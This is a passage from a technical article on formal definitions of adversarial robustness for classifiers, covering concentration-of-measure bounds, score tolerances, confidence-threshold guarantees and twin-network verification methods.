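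This theorem does not apply to a perfect classifier. A classifier with its boundary at radius 1.15 makes no errors, and every input is 0.15 from the boundary. It still violates naive global robustness, but only in the empty space between the spheres. In the same study, training a simpler network on unlimited data did produce a perfect boundary.

Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the argument in 2018 to any concentrated distribution. If a classifier's error rate exceeds α(ε₁), more than half of all inputs lie within ε₁ of an error. Otherwise the inputs further away would have probability at least one half, and expanding that set by ε₁ would cover so much probability that it had to include an error, even though every input in the set is more than ε₁ from one. All but at most α(ε₂) of the inputs then lie within ε₁ + ε₂ of an error. For Gaussian inputs and a 1% error rate, setting ε₁ and ε₂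 to about 2.33 each shows that 99% of inputs lie within 4.7 of an error. The theorem also covers inputs with independent features, under Hamming distance. With n features and a fixed error rate, an attacker needs to change only a number of them proportional to √n.

### Images from a generator

Fawzi and colleagues model images more realistically by assuming that a generator produces each one from a Gaussian vector, called a latent vector. If the generator is smooth, a small change to the latent vector causes only a small change to the image, so the Gaussian calculation still applies. For a generator with Lipschitz constant K and a classifier with two equally likely labels, at least a fraction 2Φ(ε/K) − 1 of the images are within ε of an image with the other label.

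They trained generators with 100 latent dimensions on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number pictures, and estimated each one's smoothness. For CIFAR-10, they concluded that for any classifier, at least a quarter of generated images can change label under a perturbation at most 10% as long as a typical image vector. The three networks they tested were far more fragile. Perturbations of 0.02% were enough to change the label of a quarter of the images for two ordinary networks, and 0.2% for one trained to resist attacks. The theorem therefore does not rule out a classifier 50 times as robust as the best of the three.

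By the same argument, if human vision withstands small perturbations, then no smooth generator with a very large number of latent dimensions can describe natural images, because such a generator would make human vision fragile too.

### Do real images meet the assumptions?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the sphere bound a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible. Each theorem makes an assumption about the distribution of inputs, and researchers have checked two of these assumptions on real data.

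One is that the density is bounded. The bounds for the sphere and cube hold for any finite density, but they become vacuous if the density grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, n. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that robustness requires a similar condition. If a classifier is correct throughout the L2 ball of radius ε around all but a share δ of inputs, then at least one class has all but a share δ of its inputs in a region of volume at most C·e^(−nε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. They call such a class "concentrated", a confusing term because the property has little to do with concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localized" instead.

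For n = 784 and ε = 0.1, the volume has to shrink by a factor of about 10³⁴. Shortening the sides of a cube from 1 to 0.9 shrinks its volume even more, by a factor of about 10³⁶. Small volume isn't sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the regions are also well separated, so the distances between classes in real datasets matter.

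They also construct an example on the sphere that defeats the bound of Shafahi and colleagues. The distances of one class's inputs from a chosen point are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so the density of that class rises without limit towards the point. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Only 10% of the first class's inputs therefore lie within 0.01 of a boundary drawn around that class, however many dimensions there are.

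In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for localization on pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food and AI-generated images, each at several resolutions. For each class, they fitted the smallest box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. For the seeds, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths was about 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 by 96. With such small volumes, the cube bound gives a probability below zero for any realistic perturbation. At 96 by 96, the bound would become informative only if pixels changed by almost the full range from black to white.

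The boxes are probably too small. Many classes had only a few hundred original images, which the researchers expanded to at least 30,000 with flips, crops and other edits, so new images of the same class could well fall outside the boxes. But the cube bound would apply only if the estimates were wrong by an enormous factor.

Researchers have also checked the other assumption, concentration of measure. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that estimates it from samples by searching for sets that grow as little as possible. Prescott and colleagues improved the search by using half-spaces. On artificial Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, their method found a set containing half of the inputs that grew to 84.18% at an L∞ radius of 1, close to the exact minimum of 84.13%. On CIFAR-10, they found a set containing about 5% of the images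 that grew to only 6.3% at the commonly used radius of 8/255, where the 2019 method had found nothing below 18%. Results were similar for MNIST and two other image collections, and Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the main reason existing classifiers are fragile.

This is good evidence against applying the theorems about errors to these datasets, at least for L∞. It is weaker evidence that robust classifiers are possible, because a half-space with few images near its edge may not separate cats from dogs. The calculation also counts only inputs near mistakes, so it leaves out inputs that are near the boundary between the true classes but not near a mistake.

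The smooth generator is a less settled case. Fawzi and colleagues measured smoothness on their own generators. They also proved a version of their bound for generators that only approximate the real distribution, but did not measure how good the approximation was. In related work, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) avoids assumptions about trained models by considering untrained ones. It uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that image networks with random weights have adversarial examples, but leaves open how training affects them.

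High dimension alone does not make robustness impossible either. Shafahi and colleagues consider enlarging every MNIST image by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. They prove that this multiplies the best achievable L2 radius by exactly b. It also multiplies each image's L2 norm by b, so relative to its norm, an image is as hard to protect as before.

The radius does not grow this way in real networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 networks and found that at higher resolution, a smaller average change per pixel was enough for an attack to succeed. For one network design trained to resist attacks, the mean squared change needed to relabel 90% of the seed pictures fell about thirtyfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. But the larger pictures have 39 times as many pixels, so the total L2 distance rose slightly, from about 2.9 to 3.2. These networks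 therefore became no easier to attack within a fixed L2 radius, but they did not gain the sixfold increase in radius that enlarging the images would allow in principle. The researchers leave open whether the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

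## Does it help to limit the change in scores instead of labels?

The label changes abruptly at a decision boundary, but the scores behind it usually change gradually. If a definition limits how much each score may change between nearby inputs, a classifier with several labels can satisfy it at every input. This limit alone does not keep any label fixed, but the label cannot change between nearby inputs where the margin (the gap between the two highest scores) is more than twice the limit.

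### The tolerance definition

For a perturbation radius ε and a score tolerance η, the requirement is

$$\forall x, x' \in X:\quad \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |f_i(x) - f_i(x')| \le \eta \quad \text{for every class } i$$

*Reluplex* briefly introduced a global limit on changes in scores in 2017. Later that year, Katz and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for the drawbacks they saw in local robustness, and added that inputs on either side of a boundary need only "similar (instead of identical)" treatment. Because the global definition was very hard to check, they recommended a local version for the time being, which compares the scores at one chosen input with those around it.

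Both papers tested networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Each network scores five possible instructions to the pilot, such as a strong right turn, and selects the one with the best score. So although the definition doesn't mention labels, it was first proposed in work on networks that choose between them.

In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) ask for the smallest η that holds for a given ε, instead of asking whether a chosen η holds. They apply the definition to one output at a time, as do Fukuda and colleagues in 2026. For ordinary networks on images, some finite η always holds because pixels have a limited range, so the important question is how small η can be. Finding the smallest η can take a long time. For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values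 with zero, Wurm proves that even checking a single proposed η is co-NP-complete in L∞, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Why a boundary does not refute it

If the scores are continuous, the two highest are tied at a boundary and nearly equal close to it. In the one-feature classifier, the score of label 0 is always 0, while the score of label 1 rises from −0.004 at x = 0.69 to 0.005 at x = 0.70. The label changes because label 1 now has the higher score, but that score has moved by only 0.009.

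The chain from 0.4 to 0.7 refuted the naive property, but it does not refute a property that limits the change in scores. At 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the score of label 1 is −0.275, −0.181, −0.088 and 0.005. Each step changes the score by about 0.093, which is within a tolerance of 0.1, and the label switches because these changes add up.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that scores can have a finite Lipschitz constant but labels cannot, because every function with such a constant is continuous and a label jumps at a boundary. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) states that, in general, keeping a classification fixed requires a Lipschitz constant of zero, because any positive constant allows nearby inputs to be classified differently.

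### Small changes that matter and large ones that do not

Suppose a classifier has two classes and its scores are softmax outputs. With η = 0.05, the tolerance definition and the label can disagree in both directions:

| Scores at x | Scores at x′ | Largest change | Within η = 0.05? | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.02 | Yes | No |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.39 | No | Yes |

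Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, blame the label-based definition for such disagreements. Their example is an unclear handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. If a small perturbation lowers this to 49%, the label flips, although the confidence has hardly changed. If the perturbation raises it to 91%, the label stays the same, so the label-based definition allows a large and unjustified jump in confidence.

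Whether it helps to limit the change in scores depends on how people use the output. For a doctor who sees the probabilities, 51% and 49% mean nearly the same thing. But if a machine acts on the label alone, a change from 51% to 49% can reverse its decision.

### The 2η rule

A tolerance does guarantee some labels. Suppose class a has the highest score at x, and the margin there is m. At any x′ within ε, the score of a has dropped by at most η, and the score of any other class j has risen by at most η. Therefore

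$$f_a(x') - f_j(x') \;\ge\; \bigl(f_a(x) - \eta\bigr) - \bigl(f_j(x) + \eta\bigr) \;\ge\; m - 2\eta$$

If the margin m is greater than 2η, class a still has the highest score at x′. So the label stays the same throughout the ball around any input with a margin that large.

With η = 0.05, the rule covers only margins above 0.10, so it doesn't cover the input with scores 0.51 and 0.49, whose margin is 0.02. The factor of 2 is necessary in general, because scores of 0.55 and 0.45 can tie when each moves by 0.05.

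The rule can still be stricter than necessary for a particular classifier. In the one-feature classifier with ε = 0.1, the smallest valid η is 0.0932, so the rule requires a margin above 0.1864. It therefore covers inputs below 0.495 or above 0.895, although the label is stable below 0.595 and above 0.795. The excluded range is twice as wide as necessary because only one of the two scores changes. Limiting the change in the difference between two scores directly avoids this loss. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes such a method, which uses a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes.

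An experiment by Casadio and colleagues shows that limiting the change in scores often doesn't guarantee the label. They trained small networks on pictures of clothing and of German traffic signs, then used the verification tool Marabou to check the regions around 200 test images from each collection, with ε = 0.1 in L∞ and a tolerance of η = 10. For the clothing network trained with a Lipschitz condition, the scores stayed within the tolerance around all 200 images, but the correct label was constant around only 34% of them. For the traffic-sign network, the figures were 97% and 4.5%. Misclassified images probably explain only a small part of the gap, since larger networks trained in the same way correctly classified 87% of the clothing test images and 93% of the traffic signs. A tolerance of 10 guarantees a label only where the margin exceeds 20, and many images evidently had smaller margins.

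### The scale of the scores

A developer can also meet a strict tolerance without making any label more stable. Dividing all scores by 1,000 leaves every label unchanged but makes the smallest valid η 1,000 times smaller. *LiST* (2026), on training networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, likewise uses the fact that dividing the scores by a number divides the Lipschitz constant by that number. This scaling doesn't affect the 2η rule, because the margins shrink too. A tolerance is therefore informative about a classifier only when compared with its margins.

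It also matters whether the tolerance applies to logits or to softmax outputs. Katz and colleagues apply it to the network's raw outputs. In a two-class network, if one logit rises from 10 to 20 while the other stays at 0, the logit changes by 10, but the softmax confidence barely changes because it was already above 0.9999.

### Tolerances and Lipschitz constants

If no score has a Lipschitz constant above K, then η = Kε is a valid tolerance for every ε. For a network made of successive layers, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound on K. Brau and colleagues warn that this product is usually far too high, which makes the resulting η too large to be useful unless training has kept K small.

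In this form, the 2η rule gives each input a safe distance of m/(2K). Brau and colleagues state a version for other ways of measuring the change in scores. If K limits the L2 length of the change in all scores together, the divisor is √2·K, because two scores cannot both change by the maximum. Once K is known, running the network once gives the margin m, and so the safe distance. Leino and colleagues use a bound of this kind to decide when a classifier should abstain.

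Meeting a tolerance η does not imply the Lipschitz condition, as Casadio and colleagues point out, because a tolerance does not limit how abruptly a score changes within ε. A score that jumps by 0.05 between inputs one millionth apart can satisfy η = 0.05, even though its K is at least 50,000. In their experiment, no network satisfied the Lipschitz condition around any image, even though some met the tolerance around nearly every image. But the comparison was uneven, because they set K to 10, which at ε = 0.1 implies a tolerance of 1, ten times stricter than the tolerance they tested.

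A tolerance does limit changes over longer distances if the domain is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its inputs. Dividing the line into steps, as in the chain proof, and adding up the changes gives

$$|f_i(x) - f_i(x')| \;\le\; \left\lceil \frac{\|x - x'\|}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil \eta$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For distances much larger than ε, a score therefore behaves almost as if its Lipschitz constant were η/ε. If the domain consists of separate pieces more than ε apart, the tolerance does not limit how much scores differ between pieces.

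Wurm notes a stronger result for the Lipschitz condition itself. If all pairs of inputs within ε of each other satisfy |f_i(x) − f_i(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖, then all other pairs do too, whatever ε is. The same division into steps proves this, because the step lengths add up exactly to the distance between the two inputs.

These longer-range limits can be severe. With ε = 0.1 in L∞, ten steps are enough to get from any image to any other, so if η = 0.05 and the scores are softmax outputs, no score can vary by more than 0.5 over the whole input space. A classifier of cats and dogs that is 99% confident in "cat" for one image must then give "cat" at least 0.49 for every image, so its confidence in "dog" never exceeds 51%. With ε = 2/255, crossing the space can take 128 steps, so the same η no longer rules out confident predictions of both classes.

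### Is it the wrong property for classifiers?

Izza and Marques-Silva call conditions on output values "uninteresting" for classifiers, because inputs with similar output values can still be put in different classes. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that we can't tell from the largest change in a network's outputs whether its classification changes.

The objection doesn't apply when a network outputs a number instead of a class. Wang and colleagues simulated a car that follows another one and uses a network to estimate the distance between them from camera images. In their simulation, distances from 0.5 to 1.9 are safe, and they calculated that the car stays safe if the estimate is never off by more than 0.14. The network's error on their dataset was at most 0.0730, and they proved that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 moves the estimate by at most 0.0568. The total is 0.1298, within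 the limit of 0.14.

Here the control system determines the acceptable tolerance. After subtracting the network's own error of 0.0730, 0.067 is left for perturbations. The error is the less reliable number because it is only the largest one observed, and a new image could produce a larger one.

Other researchers use similar limits for networks that don't output labels. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) applies them to a drone's controller, though only around training inputs. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) uses K to limit how much perturbations can affect a network that prepares data for transmission. Such limits are harder to interpret for an image classifier. Casadio and colleagues consider the Lipschitz condition the most desirable of the definitions they compare, but also the least interpretable. They ask what it would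 mean for output probabilities to differ by no more than twice the distance between two images.

For classifiers, the objection is correct about a tolerance alone, as the example of 0.51 and 0.49 shows. But anyone who knows η can compute the margin at a new input and use the 2η rule to check whether the label is guaranteed to stay the same. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen themselves propose guaranteeing a fixed label wherever the margin reaches some threshold, and a tolerance of η provides this guarantee for every threshold above 2η.

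But that threshold may be much higher than necessary, because η depends on the largest change in scores anywhere in the input space, even if that change doesn't alter the label. Suppose the largest change in a two-class classifier is a drop in confidence from 0.99 to 0.60. Then η is 0.39, and the rule covers only inputs with a margin above 0.78, which means confidence above 0.89. If perturbations change labels only where the margin is below 0.1, the rule leaves out every input with a margin between 0.1 and 0.78, even though their labels are stable.

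## Can the guarantee cover only confident predictions?

A definition can set a confidence threshold directly and require a stable label only where the classifier meets it, whereas the 2η rule derives a margin threshold from a score tolerance. A classifier with several labels can satisfy such a definition if its confidence is low near every decision boundary. Published versions differ in how they measure confidence, which perturbations they cover, and whether one or both of two nearby inputs must be confident.

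### Confident detections in security

Chen and colleagues proposed an early version in 2021 for classifiers that label inputs as malicious or benign. Such a classifier computes one score f(x) and returns "malicious" if the score is zero or more. The sigmoid function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns the score into a probability that the input is malicious.

They single out low-cost features, which an attacker can set to almost any value with little effort. Their detector of hidden cryptocurrency mining uses seven features, and one of them records whether a website uses a hash function from a known list. An attacker can get around this feature by giving the function another name. If J is the set of low-cost features, the high-confidence property is

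$$\forall x, x':\quad \bigl(x_i = x'_i \text{ for all } i \notin J\bigr) \,\wedge\, \sigma(f(x)) \ge \tau \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') \ge 0$$

This means that if the classifier calls an input malicious with confidence of at least τ, an attacker cannot get it classified as benign by changing only low-cost features. Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.98. The formula contains no ε because an attacker can change a low-cost feature to any value. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs classified as benign, so a small change could still switch a website's classification from confidently benign to malicious and cause a false alarm.

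The property lets low-cost features influence only close decisions. In the mining detector, only the hash feature is low-cost. For each combination of values of the other six features, the detector must therefore either flag the website whatever the value of the hash feature or never reach 98% confidence.

A classifier can satisfy the property trivially by ignoring the low-cost features, as one of the study's decision-tree models did for the mining task. But ignoring them can lower the detection rate. In detecting spam links on Twitter, a tree model without the four low-cost features caught 79.9% of the spam. A classifier that used all features and satisfied the property caught 97.6%, but it wrongly flagged 5.4% of legitimate links. An ordinary classifier caught 99.0% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. The guarantee in this task covered a change to any one of the four features, not to several at once.

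In training, Chen and colleagues aim for a condition stricter than the high-confidence property, that changing low-cost features never lowers the score by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)). At τ = 0.98 this limit is 3.89, which is also the lowest score that counts as confident, so a confident score cannot fall below zero. The condition is a score tolerance that applies only to decreases. It is stricter because it also forbids some drops that leave the label "malicious", such as a drop from 10 to 5.

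Another property, redundancy, covers attackers who change several cheap features together. These features are divided into groups. For example, an account's total and daily numbers of tweets form one group. A confident detection must hold unless the attacker changes at least one feature in every group.

### A threshold on the margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence by the margin and allow any number of classes. Write m(x) for the margin at x, μ for a threshold on the margin, and P(x) for the set of inputs that a perturbation can produce from x. This set may be a ball around an image, or all versions of the image that are brighter by up to some amount. For a class c, the requirement is

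$$\forall x,\ \forall x' \in P(x):\quad F(x) = c \,\wedge\, m(x) \ge \mu \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') = c$$

Under this definition, no perturbation may change the label of an input that the classifier assigns to class c with a margin of at least μ. If this holds for one μ, it holds for every higher μ, since a higher threshold covers fewer inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore look for the smallest μ for which it holds, which they call the minimal globally robust bound. They compare this to finding the largest radius around an input within which the label doesn't change, instead of testing a single radius.

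In the one-feature classifier with ε = 0.1, inputs exactly 0.1 from the boundary have a margin of 0.0932, so a margin threshold just above that, half of what the 2η rule required, is enough for both labels.

The bound is practically zero if the perturbation doesn't change the label of any input in class c. If the perturbation can turn any image into any other, the bound lies just above the largest margin the classifier ever gives to class c, so the guarantee covers no inputs in that class.

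Some label changes also matter less than others. A developer might accept a perturbed image of a dog being classified as a cat, but not as a truck. The targeted version of the definition therefore replaces the conclusion F(x′) = c with F(x′) ≠ t, where t is the label to rule out. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen studied a network that classifies handwritten digits, using a perturbation that blackens a 5 by 5 square near the centre of the image. For images classified as 5, the bound on the margin was 2 against the label 4 and 13 against the label 0. An image classified as 5 with a margin of 6 is therefore guaranteed not to become a 4, but the guarantee does not rule out a 0.

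### One confident input or two

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues took up the idea of Chen's group and stated it for softmax confidence, with any number of classes and changes to any feature:

$$\forall x, x' \in X:\quad \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \,\wedge\, \text{conf}(x) > \tau \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x')$$

Here conf(x) is the confidence at x. This is the one-sided version, because only x has to be confident. Its neighbour x′ must have the same label, however low the confidence at x′ is. The original definition also lets each feature have its own radius. A variant for fairness compares people who differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender.

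Athavale and colleagues argue that a definition must allow different labels near a boundary, but that confident predictions should withstand perturbations. With continuous scores, the top classes tie at a boundary, so confidence there is at most 0.5. The one-sided version limits how quickly confidence may rise on either side, since no input within ε of a differently labelled one may have confidence above τ.

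In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues argued that this is often too strict and proposed a symmetric version, in which both inputs must be confident:

$$\forall x, x' \in X:\quad \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \,\wedge\, \text{conf}(x) > \tau \,\wedge\, \text{conf}(x') > \tau \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x')$$

In their example, a network classifies a picture as a dog with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels changes the classification to a cat with 60% confidence. The one-sided version forbids this. But a user who rejects every prediction with confidence below 80%, or has a person check it, would never accept the cat prediction. Athavale and colleagues therefore consider the change harmless, and the symmetric version with τ = 0.8 permits it. A change to a cat with more than 80% confidence would still be a violation, because the user would probably believe it.

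The first row below is their example, and the others follow from the two definitions with τ = 0.8. The two pictures in each row are within ε of each other.

| Original picture | Perturbed picture | One-sided version | Symmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, 95% | Cat, 60% | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Dog, 95% | Cat, 85% | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Dog, 79% | Cat, 95% | Forbidden | Permitted |
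| Dog, 79% | Cat, 60% | Permitted | Permitted |

The symmetric version is also easier to satisfy because the confident regions of different labels need only be more than ε apart. For Gaussian inputs with ε = 1 and two equally likely labels, at least 38% of inputs must then have low confidence if the two labels' confident regions are equally large, down from the 68% given earlier.

### Who is left unprotected?

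Neither version protects someone who acts on low-confidence labels. The argument for the symmetric version also depends on the system rejecting those labels. Athavale and colleagues applied that version, with τ as low as 0.6, to an ACAS Xu network, which always selects an instruction. If the pilot receives that instruction whatever its confidence, the guarantee still allows a small sensor error to change a right turn at 95% confidence into a left turn at 55%.

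Users who do reject uncertain predictions have a different problem, shown in the third row of the table. They see only the perturbed picture. If the classifier calls it a cat with 95% confidence, the symmetric guarantee ensures only that the original was also classified as a cat or had a confidence of 80% or less, in which case the user would have rejected it. An attacker could therefore take a picture that should have gone to a person and get it accepted under a different label. The one-sided guarantee rules this out because it requires every input within ε of a confident cat to be classified as a cat.

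Both versions also allow an attacker to lower the classifier's confidence. Its confidence that a picture shows a dog may fall from 95% to 60%, and the system then rejects a picture it would otherwise have handled correctly. An attacker who does this often enough could flood human reviewers with easy cases.

### Why τ cannot be 0.5 with two classes

A lower threshold protects more predictions. With two classes, however, the one-sided version at τ = 0.5 is by definition the same as the naive property, because the predicted class always has confidence of at least 0.5.

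The two softmax values add up to 1, so confidence is 0.5 when the scores are tied and higher everywhere else. Suppose the naive property fails, so that two inputs within ε of each other have different labels. Their scores cannot both be tied, since a tie-breaking rule gives every tied input the same label. At least one of the inputs therefore has confidence above 0.5, so the pair also violates the one-sided version. Conversely, any pair that violates the one-sided version has two different labels within ε, so it violates the naive property. By the chain proof, no classifier that uses both labels on a connected input space can satisfy either property.

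The symmetric version at τ = 0.5 does not apply to pairs in which either input has tied scores. A two-class classifier could satisfy it only if its two scores were exactly equal throughout a strip wide enough to keep inputs with different labels more than ε apart, as in Wurm's artificial example.

With three or more classes, confidence can fall below 0.5 without a tie, as with softmax values of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The guarantee at τ = 0.5 doesn't cover such inputs, so it is weaker than the naive property. The two are the same only when every input's confidence exceeds τ, which with ten classes is certain for any τ below 0.1.

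With two classes, a threshold slightly above 0.5 is possible but demanding. At τ = 0.51, the margin cannot exceed 0.04 at any input within ε of a different label. Athavale and colleagues reported in 2024 that two of their two-class networks, one predicting income and one predicting bar exam results, were robust for confidence values above 0.5. A proof at a threshold so close to 0.5 means either that the two scores are almost equal around every boundary or that the network has no boundary in the tested range.

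### The same labels with different confidence

Rescaling all scores changes no label, but it does change the confidence. For the animal picture with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax formula gives:

| Scores multiplied by | Cat, dog, fox | Label | Confidence | Covered at τ = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | Cat | 0.37 | No |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | Cat | 0.67 | No |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | Cat | 0.87 | No |
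| 5 | 10, 5, 0 | Cat | 0.99 | Yes |

A threshold of 0.9 therefore does not by itself describe how stable a prediction is. Whether a classifier passes also depends on the scale of its scores. With ε = 0.1, the one-feature classifier satisfies the one-sided version at τ = 0.6. Multiplying its scores by 10 leaves the boundary in the same place but makes the classifier fail, because the input 0.6 now has label 0 with a confidence of 0.71 while 0.7 has label 1.

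At τ = 0.75, rescaling instead makes the guarantee more useful. The original classifier passes only vacuously, because its confidence never exceeds 0.66. After rescaling by a factor of 10, it still passes, and the guarantee covers every input below 0.577 or above 0.812, about three quarters of the range from 0 to 1.

A developer could exploit this, as with a score tolerance. If a two-class classifier's scores are bounded, dividing them by a large enough number brings its confidence below any chosen τ above 0.5 at every input. The classifier then passes only because the guarantee covers none of its predictions.

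The threshold needs to be tied to something outside the scores, and calibration can tie it to accuracy. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error, a standard measure of the mismatch, is the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy. Athavale and colleagues mention calibration when they discuss the limits of their method but treat it as a separate research problem.

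The definitions suggest that calibration cannot be kept entirely separate from the guarantee. A common way to calibrate a network is to divide all its scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. If this lowers every confidence, an existing proof of either version still holds at the same τ, because fewer predictions qualify. If it raises them, new predictions come under the guarantee and the proof may no longer be valid. Calibration also describes averages over typical data, while the guarantee covers every input, including noise, where a classifier whose confidence is accurate on photographs may still be 99% confident.

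A threshold on the margin also depends on the scale of the scores. In the networks that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested, the largest attainable margin ranged from 3.3 to 147, so a margin of 10 is impossible in one network and 7% of the maximum in another. They report each bound as a percentage of the largest attainable margin, and multiplying the scores does not change that percentage.

### Thresholds that few inputs reach

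Athavale and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that a low-confidence network can pass vacuously, but replied that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway. That is a reason to want better calibration, but it doesn't help a user determine whether a particular proof covers any inputs. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues tested some inputs during verification to see whether any had confidence above τ. They found such inputs for every network except the one for ACAS Xu, so the proofs for that network may be vacuous.

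One confident input is enough to keep the guarantee from being empty, but the guarantee may still cover no real images. For one of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's digit networks, the most confident image in the dataset reached about 30% of the largest attainable margin. The average bound was 9% when the perturbation blackened a 5 by 5 square in a corner, so real images could qualify. It was about 80% for a rotation of 10 degrees and 93% for shifts of one to three pixels. Bounds that high exclude every image in the dataset, even though some artificial inputs exceed them.

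The bounds can be so high because the definition covers meaningless noise as well as recognisable digits. A single noise image with a large margin raises the bound for all images if the perturbation can change its label.

Calibration does not prevent this problem, since a calibrated classifier may have few confident predictions for the guarantee to cover. One of the networks from 2024 predicts credit risk and is right 71% of the time. A calibrated two-class classifier with that accuracy has an average confidence of 0.71. Its confidence is never below 0.5, so at most 43% of its predictions can have confidence above 0.99.

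With a proof of the one-sided version, it is useful to report the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with confidence above τ. If the guarantee holds, the classifier is locally robust with radius ε at each of these inputs, so its verified robust accuracy is at least that share. The symmetric version does not give this lower bound, because a confident input may still have a differently labelled neighbour with low confidence.

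## How are tolerance and confidence guarantees checked, and on what networks?

Verifiers for both kinds of guarantee use two copies of the network to search for a pair of nearby inputs that breaks the guarantee. This search quickly becomes harder as the network grows. The networks in published experiments have between seven and several thousand hidden neurons, far fewer than everyday image classifiers.

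### Two copies of one network

The basic technique is called self-composition, and Athavale and colleagues applied it to confidence guarantees in 2024. It starts by writing the network's computation as a set of equations, with a variable for each input, each neuron and each score. It then writes the same equations again with new variables. Two further conditions complete the problem:

- The two inputs must be close, for example |x_i − x′_i| ≤ ε for every feature i.
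- The outputs must break the guarantee. For a tolerance guarantee, some score must differ by more than η. For the one-sided confidence guarantee, the first copy must have confidence above τ and the two labels must differ.

Any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the guarantee holds for every pair of inputs.

The equations are linear except at the ReLU units, each of which either passes its input on or outputs zero. An exact solver may have to consider both cases for every unit, which means up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations for a network with 300 ReLUs and up to 2⁶⁰⁰ for two copies of it. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but the running time still rises steeply. Wang and colleagues timed two exact methods on small networks that predict a car's fuel consumption. With 16 hidden neurons, the Reluplex algorithm took eight hours and a mixed-integer solver took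 less than a second. With 32, Reluplex did not finish within a day and the mixed-integer solver took 74 seconds. With 64, neither finished within a day.

### Why the difference has to be tracked

To handle larger networks, verifiers calculate ranges that are certain to contain every possible value but may be wider than necessary. If the guarantee holds throughout these ranges, it is proved; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

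Ranges calculated for each copy separately are usually much too wide. In the one-feature classifier, the score of label 1 lies between −0.647 and 0.285. This range alone would allow the scores of two inputs to differ by up to 0.932, however close the inputs are. Subtracting one copy's equation from the other's shows that the difference is 0.932(x − x′), which is at most 0.0932 for ε = 0.1, a tenth of the first bound.

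Wang and colleagues give an example with ReLUs, in which both inputs lie between −1 and 1:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + 0.5x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-0.5x_1 + x_2), \quad \text{output} = \text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$$

For ε = 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.2. Each hidden neuron ranges from 0 to 1.5, so analyzing each copy of the network separately only bounds its output between 0 and 1.5. That allows a change of 1.5, which is 7.5 times the actual limit.

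Tracking the difference gives a much tighter bound. The value entering each hidden neuron changes by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, and a ReLU cannot enlarge a change. So h₁ and h₂ each change by at most 0.15 and the output by at most 0.3, which is 1.5 times the true maximum. The bound is still too large because it allows h₁ to rise by 0.15 while h₂ falls by 0.15, which would require x₂ to increase and decrease at the same time.

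### Bounds for a score tolerance

Wang and colleagues built their 2022 method on this idea. They add a variable at every hidden neuron for the difference between the two copies, and call this interleaving the twin networks. The method analyses a few layers at a time and uses the resulting ranges as the starting point for later layers.

It also replaces most ReLUs with linear inequalities. If the value entering a ReLU changes by Δ, its output changes by an amount between 0 and Δ. When Δ may be anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the method uses

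$$\frac{l(u-\Delta)}{u-l} \;\le\; \Delta_{\text{out}} \;\le\; \frac{u(\Delta-l)}{u-l}$$

These inequalities allow every possible change but also some impossible ones. With l = −0.15 and u = 0.15, they allow the output to change by 0.075 even when Δ is zero. The method therefore treats a limited number of neurons exactly, choosing those where the inequalities are loosest.

For fuel networks with 8 to 32 hidden neurons, the tolerances were 13% to 40% above the exact values. The largest network classified handwritten digits and had 5,824 hidden neurons. For ε = 2/255 in L∞, the calculation took 3.5 hours and covered every possible image, including noise. The network's exact tolerance is unknown, but attacks on real images give a lower limit. For one score, the smallest valid η lies between 0.519 and 1.521. By the 2η rule, a tolerance of 1.521 on every score protects a label only where the margin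 exceeds 3.04. Wang and colleagues do not report the margins, so it isn't clear how many digits this would cover.

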